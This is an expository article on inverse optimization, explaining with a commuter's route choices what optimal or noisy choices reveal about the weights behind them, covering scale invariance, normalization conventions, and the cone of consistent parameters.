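# What observed best choices reveal about the objective behind them: scale invariance, sets of consistent parameters, and what training losses select

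## Inferring an objective from choices that are optimal

Inverse optimization infers a decision-maker's objective from the decisions it made. Ordinary optimization runs in the other direction, finding the best decision for a given objective and constraints. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their survey *Inverse Optimization*, call the model that does this the forward model. Their inverse model searches for parameters that make an observed decision optimal. For example, a forward model might find the best route for a driver who hates tolls, while an inverse model would start from the route the driver took and work out how much the driver must hate tolls.

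The inverse problem matters because decisions are often easier to observe than payoffs. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) describes a medical system that recommends treatments and learns from a senior doctor, who reviews each case afterwards and notes what the treatment should have been. The system may never receive data on whether the patient got better. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) gives the example of experienced delivery drivers, whose routes reflect a sense of how costly each stretch of road is.

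Economists studied this problem first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) traces revealed preference, the study of what people's choices show about their tastes, back to Samuelson in 1938. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that grew out of Afriat's 1967 theorem, which gives a test for whether a finite set of purchases could come from a consumer maximizing some utility function.

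In *Inverse Optimization* (2001), Ahuja and Orlin credit Burton and Toint with starting interest in inverse optimization problems in 1992. Burton and Toint worked on a seismic application, in which waves are assumed to take the quickest path through the ground and their arrival times are used to infer how fast they cross each patch of it. Ahuja and Orlin sought the smallest change to a given cost vector that makes a given solution optimal. They proved that if the forward problem is a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints), then so is the inverse problem, provided the change is measured by either its weighted total or its largest weighted entry.

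In machine learning, the problem arose in the study of behaviour that unfolds over time. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) studies how to extract a reward function from optimal behaviour and describes a problem it calls degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that Russell had already seen this in 1998, and that even perfect information about the optimal behaviour does not resolve it.

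### A commuter and two pairs of routes

In a small example, a chooser picks one option from a menu, the set of options available at that moment. Each option x has features φ(x), a list of numbers that both the chooser and an observer can see. The chooser's utility is a weighted sum of the features, θ·φ(x), and the observer does not know the weights θ, called the parameter vector. The chooser always takes the option with the highest utility, without error or randomness. A recorded choice of this kind is called an argmax label.

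The chooser is a commuter who picks between two routes each morning. Each route has a score for speed and a score for savings, with cheaper routes scoring higher on savings. So θ has two entries, θ₁ for speed and θ₂ for savings. The observer sees the commuter's choices on two mornings.

| Morning | Route taken (speed, savings) | Route rejected | Feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | highway (5, 2) | back road (3, 3) | d₁ = (2, −1) |
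| Tuesday | river road (2, 5) | toll bridge (3, 2) | d₂ = (−1, 3) |

The feature difference d is the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. If the highway was the best route on Monday, then its utility was at least that of the back road, which means θ·d₁ ≥ 0. The same reasoning applies on Tuesday, and the two mornings together give

2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 0

−θ₁ + 3θ₂ ≥ 0.

In words, two points of speed are worth at least one point of savings to this commuter, and three points of savings are worth at least one point of speed. The observer has learned nothing else. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 3) all satisfy both conditions. Weights of (1, 3) fail on Monday, because a commuter who cared that much about savings would have taken the back road.

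Similarly, a choice from a menu of n options gives n − 1 inequalities, one for each rejected option. Chan and colleagues state the condition as the chosen option having an objective value at least as good as that of any other feasible solution, and they point out the practical difficulty of listing those solutions. A driver with twenty stops, for example, can order them in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Early work therefore dealt mostly with integer and network problems where a finite list was possible. Ahuja and Orlin's linear programming approach replaces the list with a short set of conditions that hold exactly when the solution is optimal.

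A weighted sum is a flexible model of what someone wants, since the features can be anything the observer can compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that a quadratic objective can be written as a weighted sum if products of the original variables count as features. To model a commuter for whom extra speed matters less and less, the observer only needs to add speed squared as a third feature. The more demanding assumption is that the observer has picked the right features, and none of the inequalities in the list tests this.

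The commuter's inequalities are also satisfied by θ = (0, 0), which makes both left-hand sides zero. A commuter with these weights does not care about speed or savings, so every route ties and whichever one the commuter took was among the best. The zero vector therefore fits any choices from any menus. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues rule it out by requiring θ to have length one. Any other θ can be rescaled to length one without changing which option is best. They also note that an observer who then accepts any θ satisfying the inequalities is in effect treating all of them as equally good answers.

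### Best choices and sampled choices

Actual commuters are less consistent than this one. The standard way to represent this is the logit model, in which the probability of choosing x is exp(μθ·φ(x)) divided by the sum of the same expression over every option in the menu. Here μ controls how closely choices follow utility. Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that all options become equally likely as μ goes to zero. As μ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option goes to one, as with the argmax chooser, and options that tie for best get equal shares.

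Suppose the commuter has θ = (1, 1) and μ = 1. On Monday's menu the highway beats the back road by a margin θ·d₁ of 1, so the commuter takes the back road anyway on 1/(1 + e) of such mornings, about 27%. On Tuesday's menu the margin is 2, and the commuter takes the toll bridge about 12% of the time. Now let an observer watch both menus for long enough to know these rates. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the better route is exactly the margin, so the observer can write

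2θ₁ − θ₂ = 1

−θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 2

and (1, 1) is the only solution. The menus are the same as before and the commuter's tastes are too. The difference is that the perfect commuter supplied two inequalities and the sloppy one supplied two equations. Mistakes carry information because people make fewer of them when more is at stake.

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a person who chooses among four QR codes and receives a euro for each black square in the chosen one. With unlimited time, the person counts 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares and takes the last code. The person would have made the same choice if that code had 243 black squares, or if all 441 of its squares were black, so an observer learns the order of the codes but not the gaps between them. With only a few seconds, the person can sample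 just a handful of squares from each code and sometimes picks a worse one. These errors are rarer when the gap between two codes is wider, so an observer can infer the gaps from how often the errors occur.

Even then, the observer recovers strength of preference only relative to noise. If the commuter's weights double to (2, 2) and μ stays at 1, the error rates fall to about 12% and 2%, so the size of the weights affects behaviour, which it never does with argmax labels. But weights of (2, 2) with μ = 1/2 produce the original error rates of 27% and 12%. As Bierlaire puts it, only the products of μ and the weights are identified, which is why modellers usually set μ to 1.

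Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find the same pattern when a person compares whole courses of behaviour: comparisons with logit-type noise narrow down the reward function more than noiseless ones do. They warn that this relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on infinite data. An observer who assumes logit errors when the commuter makes some other kind will still solve two equations and get a single answer, but it will be wrong. Noise also doesn't help with options that nobody compared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the development from McFadden's 1974 logit model to current methods for training language models on human comparisons, and concludes that the reward remains only partially identified, in part because the comparisons cover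 a limited range of options. Similarly, an observer who sees the commuter choose only from Monday's menu has one equation and two unknowns, no matter how many Mondays they observe.

Treating a noisy choice as an optimal one can rule out every nonzero parameter vector. Suppose the sloppy commuter takes the back road one Monday, and an observer records that choice as an argmax label like the others. The inequalities now include 2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 0 and its reverse, so θ₂ must be exactly twice θ₁. One slip at the toll bridge adds the condition that θ₁ is exactly three times θ₂, and the only vector left is zero. Chan and colleagues divide their field along the same line, into classical methods, which require parameters that make the observed decisions exactly optimal, and data-driven methods, which allow some misfit and minimize a loss function that measures it.

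### Point identification and set identification

An observer can fail to know θ because there are too few observations, and more observations will fix that. But if two different parameter vectors lead to exactly the same behaviour, more observations of the same kind won't help. Identification is about this second problem. The question is which parameter vectors would still fit if the observer had every observation the set-up could ever produce. The parameter is point identified if exactly one vector fits, after normalization, and set identified if several do.

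With argmax labels from the two menus above, the commuter's θ is only set identified, because the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 1) both fit and neither is a rescaled copy of the other. With logit choices from the same menus, μθ is point identified.

The contrast is greatest when the same menu is repeated. Each additional morning of observing the logit commuter improves the estimate of an error rate. The argmax commuter takes the highway every Monday, so the observer learns nothing after the first. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove a general version for linear programs. For almost every cost vector, the best decision is a single corner of the bounded feasible set. A full-dimensional cone of cost vectors would have produced that same decision. Observing it again cannot shrink the cone, so narrowing the possibilities requires a different menu.

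Observed choices may identify a quantity we need that depends on θ, even when they don't identify θ itself. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) defines a quantity computed from the parameters as identified if it takes the same value at any two parameter vectors that generate the same observable behaviour.

### Recovering the weights, predicting choices, acting well

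Whether set identification is a problem depends on what the observer wants θ for. An economist may want the weights themselves, to report what a point of speed is worth in savings. The two mornings don't help much with this, since they allow both (2, 1), which makes speed worth twice as much as savings, and (2, 3), which makes it worth two thirds as much.

Someone else may only want to predict what the commuter will do. This is easy on menus already seen, and fairly easy even when the observations are noisy. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a patient with hypertension who records food intake for months. Each day's entry is a noisy reading of one underlying diet. After K days, their estimate of the diet has an expected error of at most 2σ/√K, where σ is the size of the noise. A hundred days therefore reduce the expected error to at most σ/5, but they don't narrow the cone of objectives that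 would explain the diet.

Predicting the choice from a new menu is harder, and only some menus allow a certain prediction. Suppose that on Wednesday the commuter chooses between an express lane and a local road, and the express lane is 7 points better on speed and 1 point worse on savings. The difference (7, −1) is four times d₁ plus d₂, so any θ that satisfies Monday's and Tuesday's inequalities gives the express lane at least as much utility, and strictly more unless θ is zero. We can therefore predict the express lane with certainty without knowing the weights. On Thursday the choice is between a tunnel and a ferry, and the tunnel is 1 point better on speed and 1 point worse on savings. Weights of (2, 1) favour the tunnel, (2, 3) favour the ferry, and (1, 1) make it a tie. All three are consistent with Monday's and Tuesday's choices, so those choices don't determine which option is better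 on Thursday.

A third task is to choose for the commuter, as a navigation app must, and here a mistake is acceptable when little is at stake. The usual measure is regret, which is the utility the commuter loses, judged by their true weights, when the app acts on an estimate of those weights. Skalse and colleagues point out that a unique answer is often unnecessary, because ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. That condition holds for Wednesday's menu, where any nonzero θ consistent with the two mornings gives zero regret.

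On Thursday it does not hold. If the app uses the weights (2, 3), it picks the ferry. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1). The commuter then preferred the tunnel by 1 unit of utility, so the regret is 1. If the true weights are instead (11, 10), which also fit both mornings, the regret is again 1, although this commuter is nearly indifferent between speed and savings and probably barely minded the ferry. The two regrets are not comparable because the second commuter's weights are written on a larger scale. Dividing each regret by the length of the true weight vector gives about 0.45 and 0.07, which matches common sense much better. Besbes and colleagues set the length of the true vector to one, so their bounds on regret hold per unit of its length.

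## Changes to an objective that leave every best choice the same

The two regrets on Thursday's menu were not comparable because the commuter's choices don't reveal the size of θ. If θ·φ(x) ≥ θ·φ(y) for every option y in a menu, then αθ·φ(x) ≥ αθ·φ(y) for every α > 0. A commuter with weights of (100, 100) therefore takes the same route every morning as one with weights of (1, 1). This property is called scale invariance.

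The proof needs utility to be homogeneous in the unknown parameters, so that multiplying all of them by α multiplies every option's utility by the same positive factor. Chan and colleagues point out that any weighted sum of fixed functions qualifies, however complicated the functions are. A utility of exp(θ·φ(x)) is not homogeneous, but it ranks options exactly as θ·φ(x) does, so the best choices don't reveal the scale of θ there either. The invariance breaks when part of the utility stays fixed while θ grows, because the balance between that part and the rest then changes.

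A better menu of options still doesn't reveal the length of θ. Suppose the commuter can choose any pair of speed and savings scores whose squares add up to at most 25, and picks (4, 3). That pair is the best one only if θ is a positive multiple of (4, 3), so this single choice reveals the direction of θ exactly but not its length. Ahmadi and colleagues give the general condition for menus with smooth edges like this one. The observations produce equations of the form Sθ = 0, and the p unknown weights are unique up to scale exactly when the matrix S has rank p − 1. If S had rank p, the only solution would be θ = 0.

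An experimenter who designs the menus gets no further. Washburn and Simons (2026), in *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps*, study a quantity v that settles where it maximizes −rΨ(v) − Ψ(u − v). The experimenter sets u and r, and Ψ is an unknown symmetric, bowl-shaped function with its minimum of zero at zero. At the best v, the slope of Ψ at u − v is r times its slope at v, so each observation gives a ratio of two slopes. They prove that the responses to all values of u and r determine the whole function up to a positive multiplier. (If r is always 1, v is always u/2 and the responses contain no information about Ψ at all.)

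### Known terms that fix the scale

Suppose someone buys a coffee for 3 euros, and their utility is the value of the coffee in euros minus the price. The purchase shows that they value the coffee at 3 euros or more. If they turn it down at 5 euros, they value it at 5 euros or less. Doubling the value from 4 to 8 euros would make them buy at 5 euros, so the scale of the value now affects behaviour.

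This works because the observer has fixed the weight on money at one. If utility is v − λp, where p is the price and λ is an unknown weight on money, the same two decisions show only that v/λ lies between 3 and 5. The pairs (4, 1) and (8, 2) for v and λ fit equally well. The observer can therefore learn from these decisions roughly what the coffee is worth to the buyer in euros, but not how much a euro matters to the buyer.

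A known quadratic term also fixes the scale. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) consider a chooser who picks amounts z to maximize θ·z − zᵀQz/2, where the known matrix Q makes each further unit worth less than the one before. At the best z the slope is zero, so θ = Qz exactly. If Q is the identity matrix and the chooser picks (3, 1), then θ is (3, 1). Doubling θ to (6, 2) would change the choice to (6, 2).

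The formula assumes that z can move freely in every direction. If the chooser can take at most 4 units in total, (3, 1) uses up the whole allowance, and weights of (4, 2) or (5, 3) would lead to the same choice. The formula also assumes that Q is known. Doubling Q and θ together leaves the best z unchanged, so an observer who has to infer both cannot determine their common scale. The same problem arises in control engineering, when an observer infers how heavily a controller penalizes errors and effort from the way it steers. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) sets the scale by fixing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix of effort penalties.

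*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) considers a controller with n state variables and m controls. The observer knows the controller's quadratic penalties but not its linear ones. The observed actions depend on the n + m unknown linear penalties only through m combinations of them, so the observer cannot recover them all. If only the linear penalties on the states or only those on the controls are unknown, the observer can recover them exactly when the matrix linking them to the actions has full column rank.

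The known part can be as small as a constant. Chan and colleagues describe a traffic model in which the travel time on a road is its uncongested time multiplied by 1 + θ₁(flow/capacity) plus higher powers. Take just the first power and two roads between the same places. One takes 10 minutes when empty and runs at 80% of capacity. The other takes 12 minutes when empty and runs at 25%. Drivers use both roads, so the two must take equally long, or some drivers would switch. That gives

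10(1 + 0.8θ₁) = 12(1 + 0.25θ₁)

and θ₁ = 0.4. If θ₁ were twice as large, these flows could not last. The constant 1 also prevents the zero objective from fitting, since travel times stay positive even when θ₁ is zero.

### Constants that cancel

Changing every option's utility by the same amount also leaves the best choice the same. Suppose rain takes 4 points of utility off every route. With weights of (1, 1), the highway falls from 7 to 3 and the back road from 6 to 2, so the commuter still takes the highway. As Bunch noted in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* (1991), choices only reveal information about differences in utility. If a feature has the same value for every option in a menu, it contributes nothing to those differences, so the choice from that menu is consistent with any weight on the feature.

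The weather can still matter if it interacts with something that varies between routes. For example, rain multiplied by speed is a valid feature because it differs between a fast route and a slow one. The observer can also give the commuter's age a separate weight for each route, but adding 1 to all of those weights changes every route's utility by the same amount, so the choices depend only on the differences between the weights. The econometrics text *Multiple Choice* describes the usual remedy, which is to pick one option as a base and set its weight to zero.

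Adding the same constant to every item's value also leaves the best bundle unchanged if the number of items is fixed. Someone who must pack exactly two of three books, worth 5, 3 and 1 to them, packs the first two. Subtracting 4 from each value gives 1, −1 and −3, and the first two are still the best pair. If the person could pack any number of books, the subtraction would change the best choice from all three books to only the first.

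Assignment problems have more of these constants. Suppose a planner assigns two workers to two firms, one to each. Worker A produces 8 at the first firm and 5 at the second, and worker B produces 6 and 4. Sending A to the first firm and B to the second yields 12, while the reverse yields 11. If we subtract 10 from both of A's numbers, the totals become 2 and 1, and the planner makes the same assignment, although A is now the worse worker at both firms. We can therefore infer from the assignment only that moving from the second firm to the first raises A's output by at least as much as B's, not which worker is better.

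*Identifiability and Exact Reconstruction of the Optimal Transport Cost on Finite Spaces* (González-Sanz, Groppe and Munk, 2024) studies this problem for shipments from N sources to M destinations, with the amounts at both ends fixed. Adding a constant to any row or column of the table of values leaves the best plans the same. These changes form a space of N + M − 1 dimensions, one fewer than N + M because adding 1 to every row and subtracting 1 from every column changes nothing. For a ten-by-ten table, which has 100 entries, this space has 19 dimensions, so the best plans can determine at most the other 81. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number also leaves the best plans the same, which lowers the limit to 80.

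They also give the general rule behind the book and worker examples. If every feasible choice x satisfies the same equations Ax = b, then adding Aᵀy to the objective adds the same amount, y·b, to the value of every feasible x, so the best choices stay the same. In the book example, A is a single row of ones because the number of books is fixed. A closely related method, potential shaping, changes the rewards in a problem that unfolds over time without changing the optimal behaviour.

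Other data can determine some of the constants that choices cannot. González-Sanz and colleagues show that if the observer also sees the total value of each plan, row and column constants are no longer an obstacle in principle, and enough varied plans determine the whole table. Prices also help. If we see which buyer gets which house and what each house costs, we can determine the constants for houses, because a house that became more valuable to every buyer would sell for more. We still can't determine the constants for buyers, because someone who values every house 10,000 euros more will buy the same house at the same price. Even an observer who knows the plans, the totals and the prices on both sides can find only an upper limit on the value of a match that never occurs, because a match worth more than that limit would have been made.

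### Utilities of unknown form

An observer who doesn't know that utility is a weighted sum can infer much less from best choices. On Monday the highway has a utility of 7 and the back road 6. Cubing both gives 343 and 216, so the highway still ranks higher, as it would under any increasing function. The cube of θ·φ(x) is not a weighted sum of speed and savings, so the linear model excludes it. When best choices leave only the scale of θ unknown, this is largely because the utility was assumed to be a weighted sum.

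Choices between gambles can also narrow down the objective. Suppose a commuter prefers a tunnel to a bridge and a bridge to a ferry, and can take either the bridge for certain or a gamble that leads to the tunnel with probability p and otherwise to the ferry. If the commuter maximizes expected utility and switches to the gamble at p = 0.7, the bridge's utility must be 70% of the way from the ferry's to the tunnel's. Utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 fit this, and so do 10, 17 and 20. The cubes of the first set do not, because the commuter would then switch at about p = 0.34. Skalse and colleagues recall the classic result that only positive affine transformations of utility (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant) leave all such preferences unchanged. Choices between gambles therefore reveal the ratios between differences in utility without any assumption about features, but the unit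 of utility remains arbitrary.

With logit choices, the noise sets the unit in which weights are measured, as the commuter's error rates showed. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* describes an estimated weight as a feature's effect relative to the spread of everything the observer left out.

### What disappears with the scale

The margin θ·d₁ by which the highway beats the back road is 1 for weights of (1, 1) and 100 for weights of (100, 100), so we cannot tell from the choice how strongly the commuter preferred the highway. If we knew the direction of θ, we could compare the margins of different choices. With weights of (1, 1), Tuesday's margin is twice Monday's. But weights of (2, 1) also fit both mornings, and with them Monday's margin is three times Tuesday's.

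Comparisons over time have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues monitor whether an old decision, such as a map of police districts, is still good enough as conditions change. They estimate the planner's weights once, from a period before any change, and hold them fixed. Re-estimating them at each date would put each date's loss on a different scale.

Comparing two people is harder because there is no common set of weights to hold fixed. Suppose Ana has weights of (2, 1), Ben has weights of (1, 2), and they share a car on Thursday. Ana prefers the tunnel by 1 and Ben prefers the ferry by 1, so the two routes have the same total utility. Tripling Ben's weights to (3, 6) changes none of his choices, but he then prefers the ferry by 3, which gives the ferry the higher total. We could ask both of them how much they would pay to get their way, but adding those amounts assumes that a euro matters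 equally to both.

Allowing for noise in people's choices doesn't reveal the objective's scale either. If logit estimates from one city are twice as large as those from another, commuters in the first city may care twice as much about everything, or they may choose more consistently. For this reason, Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025) warns that estimated coefficients are not comparable across studies. Strength of preference may still be real. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* says of the scale parameter that "not identifiable" is different from "not existing".

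The average of several people's weights also depends on how the observer chose to write those weights. The next table shows four ways of averaging Ana's and Ben's weights, and the route the average commuter would take on Thursday under each.

| Convention | Ana | Ben | Average | Thursday's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed weight is 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 2) | (1, 1.25) | ferry |
| Savings weight is 1 | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1.25, 1) | tunnel |
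| Weights sum to 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.5, 0.5) | tie |
| Unit length | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | (0.67, 0.67) | tie |

Setting the speed weight to 1 divides Ben's weights by a smaller number than Ana's, so Ben counts for more in the average. Setting the savings weight to 1 makes Ana count for more. The last two conventions agree here only because Ana's and Ben's weights are mirror images. A statement about their choices, such as that half of them would take the tunnel, needs no convention.

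### Choosing a normalization

Each convention in the table is a normalization that excludes the zero vector and keeps one vector from each direction it allows. The conventions differ in their other assumptions.

Scaling θ to unit length requires only that θ is not zero, so it can be used when the signs of the weights are unknown. But the average of two vectors of length one is usually shorter than one, as the table shows, so the permitted vectors don't form a convex set. An inverse problem that was a linear program is no longer one with this constraint.

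The result also depends on the units of the features. If one new point of speed equals ten old ones, weights of (1, 1) become (10, 1). Scaled to unit length, the weights change from about (0.707, 0.707) to (0.995, 0.100), even though the commuter's tastes are the same. Weights scaled to sum to one are just as sensitive to units. Erickson (2020), in *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model*, discusses a common case in which analysts rescale large features to a fixed interval to avoid numerical problems. This is harmless for prediction but changes the estimated coefficients.

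Making the weights sum to one keeps the problem linear, but it assumes that their sum is positive. That holds if people want more of every feature, but it can fail with a feature like winding, scenic roads, which some drivers enjoy and others hate. Weights of (1, −1) sum to zero, so no rescaling makes them sum to one. Weights of (1, −2) sum to −1, and dividing by −1 gives (−1, 2), which reverses every preference. Fixing the trace of a matrix of effort penalties avoids the problem, because the trace of a positive definite matrix is always positive.

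Making the absolute values of the weights sum to one also allows some weights to be positive and others negative. Chan and colleagues describe a study of cancer care that uses this normalization. The study scores the steps in patients' treatment so that the paths of patients who survived look close to optimal and the paths of those who died look far from it. Without a normalization, multiplying all the scores by ever larger numbers would widen the gap between the two groups indefinitely.

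Setting one weight to 1 or −1 is the easiest convention to interpret. If the weight on price is −1, every other weight is an amount of money. But the observer has to know that the chosen weight is not zero and which sign it has. A commuter with weights of (1, 0) on speed and savings doesn't care about savings, so no rescaling can give them a savings weight of 1. Rescaling weights of (1, 0.01) to make the savings weight 1 raises the speed weight to 100, and a few such commuters can dominate an average. If the observer gets the sign wrong, the convention excludes the true direction.

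The apparent size and midpoint of the consistent set also depend on how the weights are scaled. In a case with three weights, Zheng and colleagues report that one observed decision is compatible with 40.6% of all non-negative weights that sum to one. For our commuter, the two mornings are consistent with every direction between (3, 1) and (1, 2). These directions make up 42% of the non-negative weights if the weights sum to one, but if the weights are scaled to unit length, they span 45 of the 90 degrees, or 50%.

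Normalizing the weights removes only their scale. With two or more weights, the cone of objectives that Ahmadi and colleagues found to be consistent with a single corner decision still contains infinitely many unit-length vectors.

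## The cone of parameters consistent with the observed choices

Monday's condition, 2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 0, holds on one side of the line θ₂ = 2θ₁ and fails on the other. The line passes through the origin because weights of (0, 0) make the two sides of the condition equal. Tuesday's condition holds on one side of the line θ₂ = θ₁/3. With three weights, each boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. The weights that meet a condition form a half-space. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues define the consistent set as the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each option the chooser rejected.

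The set is a cone because any positive multiple of a consistent vector is also consistent. It is also convex, because if θ·d ≥ 0 and θ′·d ≥ 0, then (θ + θ′)·d ≥ 0. Any weighted average of two consistent vectors is therefore consistent with the choices too.

For the commuter, three times Monday's condition plus Tuesday's gives 5θ₁ ≥ 0, and Monday's plus twice Tuesday's gives 5θ₂ ≥ 0. The choices therefore show that neither weight is negative, and the observer doesn't have to assume it. If θ₁ were zero, the two conditions would force θ₂ to be zero as well, so for any nonzero weights we can divide by θ₁ and get

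1/3 ≤ θ₂/θ₁ ≤ 2.

A point of savings is worth between 1/3 and 2 points of speed. The edges of the cone point along (3, 1) and (1, 2) and are 45 degrees apart. Every consistent vector has the form a(3, 1) + b(1, 2), where a and b are at least zero.

### Corners of a linear menu

Many menus contain infinitely many options. Suppose the commuter can combine different ways of travelling and so reach any non-negative speed score x₁ and savings score x₂ that satisfy

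3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10

x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10.

This menu is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (10/3, 0), (2, 4) and (0, 5). The commuter picks (2, 4), where both limits bind.

Weights of the form a(3, 1) + b(1, 2), with a, b ≥ 0, explain this choice. They give each option a utility of a(3x₁ + x₂) + b(x₁ + 2x₂), which is at most 10a + 10b, and (2, 4) reaches that maximum. Any other weights would give higher utility to points along one of the two edges that meet at (2, 4). One edge runs to (0, 5), and (2, 4) − (0, 5) = (2, −1), which is Monday's d₁. The other runs to (10/3, 0), and (2, 4) − (10/3, 0) = (−4/3, 4), which is a multiple of Tuesday's d₂. One choice from this infinite menu therefore yields the same cone as the two mornings' choices.

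The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2) are the coefficients of the binding limits. Each is perpendicular to its edge and points out of the menu. The cone they generate is the normal cone at (2, 4). Ahmadi and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that an option of a linear program is best exactly when the weights lie in its normal cone, and is the only best option exactly when they lie in the cone's interior. In the example, the weights are in the interior when a and b are both positive. If b is zero, the weights are a multiple of (3, 1), and every option on the edge from (2, 4) to (10/3, 0) ties for best. In *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, Buchheim and Duer (2026) state the condition for a whole set of tied options: there must be multipliers, like a and b here, that are nonzero on exactly the limits that bind throughout the set.

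Such ties are rare. The normal cones at the four corners are 45, 116.6, 90 and 108.4 degrees wide, which adds up to the full circle, and a tie occurs only on the borders between them. Ahmadi and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove their Theorem 1, which states that almost every θ has a single best corner. Two corners v and w can tie only if θ·(v − w) = 0, so θ must lie on one of finitely many hyperplanes through the origin. If θ is drawn from a distribution with a density, the probability that it lies on one of them is zero. The normal cone at a corner is full-dimensional, meaning that it contains a vector that can move slightly in any direction without leaving the cone.

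However, a density excludes people who are indifferent between several best options. A commuter who cares only about speed has weights of (1, 0), and on a menu limited by x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ ≤ 5 they are indifferent between all the options with a speed of 5. Zero weights like this are not especially strange.

### Many records of one decision

Repeating a decision can't shrink its cone because the normal cone depends only on the corner, as Corollary 1 of Ahmadi and colleagues states. Relaxing the requirement of exact optimality doesn't shrink it either, since every vector in the cone still satisfies the looser requirement and others may too.

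Repetition does help if the records contain errors. Suppose an observer records the commuter's choice as (1.9, 3.9) instead of (2, 4). That option is inside the menu, where the commuter could have had more of both features, so no nonzero weights make it best. In a paper on how well a linear program fits an observed decision, Chan, Lee and Terekhov show that the classical inverse problem has no solution for any interior point, however close it is to the boundary.

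Their remedy is to find the smallest change to the record that makes it optimal. This moves the record to the nearest limit, whose coefficients are then a solution. From (1.9, 3.9) the nearest limit is 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, at a distance of 0.126, so the estimated weights are proportional to (3, 1). If the observer had recorded (1.9, 3.95), the other limit would be nearest and the weights would be proportional to (1, 2). A difference of 0.05 in one recorded score moves the estimate from one edge of the cone to the other. In both cases the observer gets a single direction, although the true choice allows a 45-degree range of directions.

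Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, describe this problem and require the corrected decision to be a corner. Both records above then become (2, 4), and the observer recovers the whole cone. If the correction picks the right corner, the cone must contain the true weights.

Given many noisy records of one decision, standard methods fit a separate best option to each record. Pooled inverse optimization, the method of Ahmadi and colleagues, fits one option to all the records and reports its cone. With squared errors, it considers every option that could be best for some weights and picks the one nearest to the average record. The true decision is one of these options, so the fitted option is at least as close to the average as the true decision is. The distance between the fitted and true decisions is therefore at most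 twice the error of the average, which explains the factor of 2 in their 2σ/√K bound. In simulations, the mean error was 30% to 39% of the bound.

The errors have to average out to zero for this to work, and that is less innocent than it sounds. If every record is a feasible option, then all the records lie on the same side of the corner, and their average settles somewhere inside the menu. (The noise here is in the records. When unobserved influences change the choice itself, the observer has to work with choice probabilities instead.)

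Pooling also makes the computation much faster. For a problem with 50 variables, 150 limits and 100 records, the standard formulation needs 15,000 yes-or-no variables, and it hit its ten-minute time limit. With 10,000 records, the pooled method took a median of 8 milliseconds when it used squared errors, because only the average record matters in that case. With absolute errors it took 8 seconds.

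The simulations also confirm that more records don't reveal the weights. The pooled method's estimated vector was in the true cone in at least 95% of cases, but its median cosine with the true weights was only 0.07 to 0.23, an angle of 77 to 86 degrees. This did not improve as the number of records rose from 10 to 10,000. In a high-dimensional space, a vector can explain a decision perfectly and still be almost perpendicular to the weights that produced it.

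Optimizing with such a vector also often fails to recover the decision it was estimated from. The estimates lay on edges of the cone, like (3, 1) in the example, so a whole face of options tied for best and the solver could return any corner of that face. With ten variables, the decisions recovered this way had a median total error of 66 to 81. The pooled estimate of the decision itself, fitted with absolute errors, had a median error of 1.5 with 10 records and 0.06 with 10,000.

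Even a very accurate pooled estimate usually lies on a face near the corner, where its cone is too small. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore add a second step that rounds the estimate to a nearby corner if this doesn't worsen the fit too much. With ten variables and squared errors, rounding found the exact corner in 75% of cases from 10 records and in all cases from 1,000. With 50 variables, the rate ranged from zero to 90%, depending on the number of records.

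Their application to diets shows how unstable the cone can be with little data. For each of 243 women, they computed the diet within a set of nutrient limits that was closest to what she had eaten. For the 217 women with two recorded days, they repeated this for each day separately. The binding limits determine the cone, and only 14% of these women had the same limits binding on both days.

### Menus with smooth edges

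A round menu has no corners, so a single choice from it reveals the direction of θ, as the earlier choice of (4, 3) did. If the squares of the two scores must sum to at most 1 and the commuter picks (0.6, 0.8), then θ₂/θ₁ is 4/3.

As a regular polygonal menu gains sides and approaches a circle, the normal cone at each corner gradually narrows. On an octagon it is 45 degrees wide, as wide as the commuter's cone after two mornings. With 360 sides it is 1 degree wide, and on a circle it is a single ray. But on a circular menu, any recording error shifts the estimated weights by the same angle, so if the observer records a point 5 degrees away from the commuter's actual choice, the weights are also off by 5 degrees.

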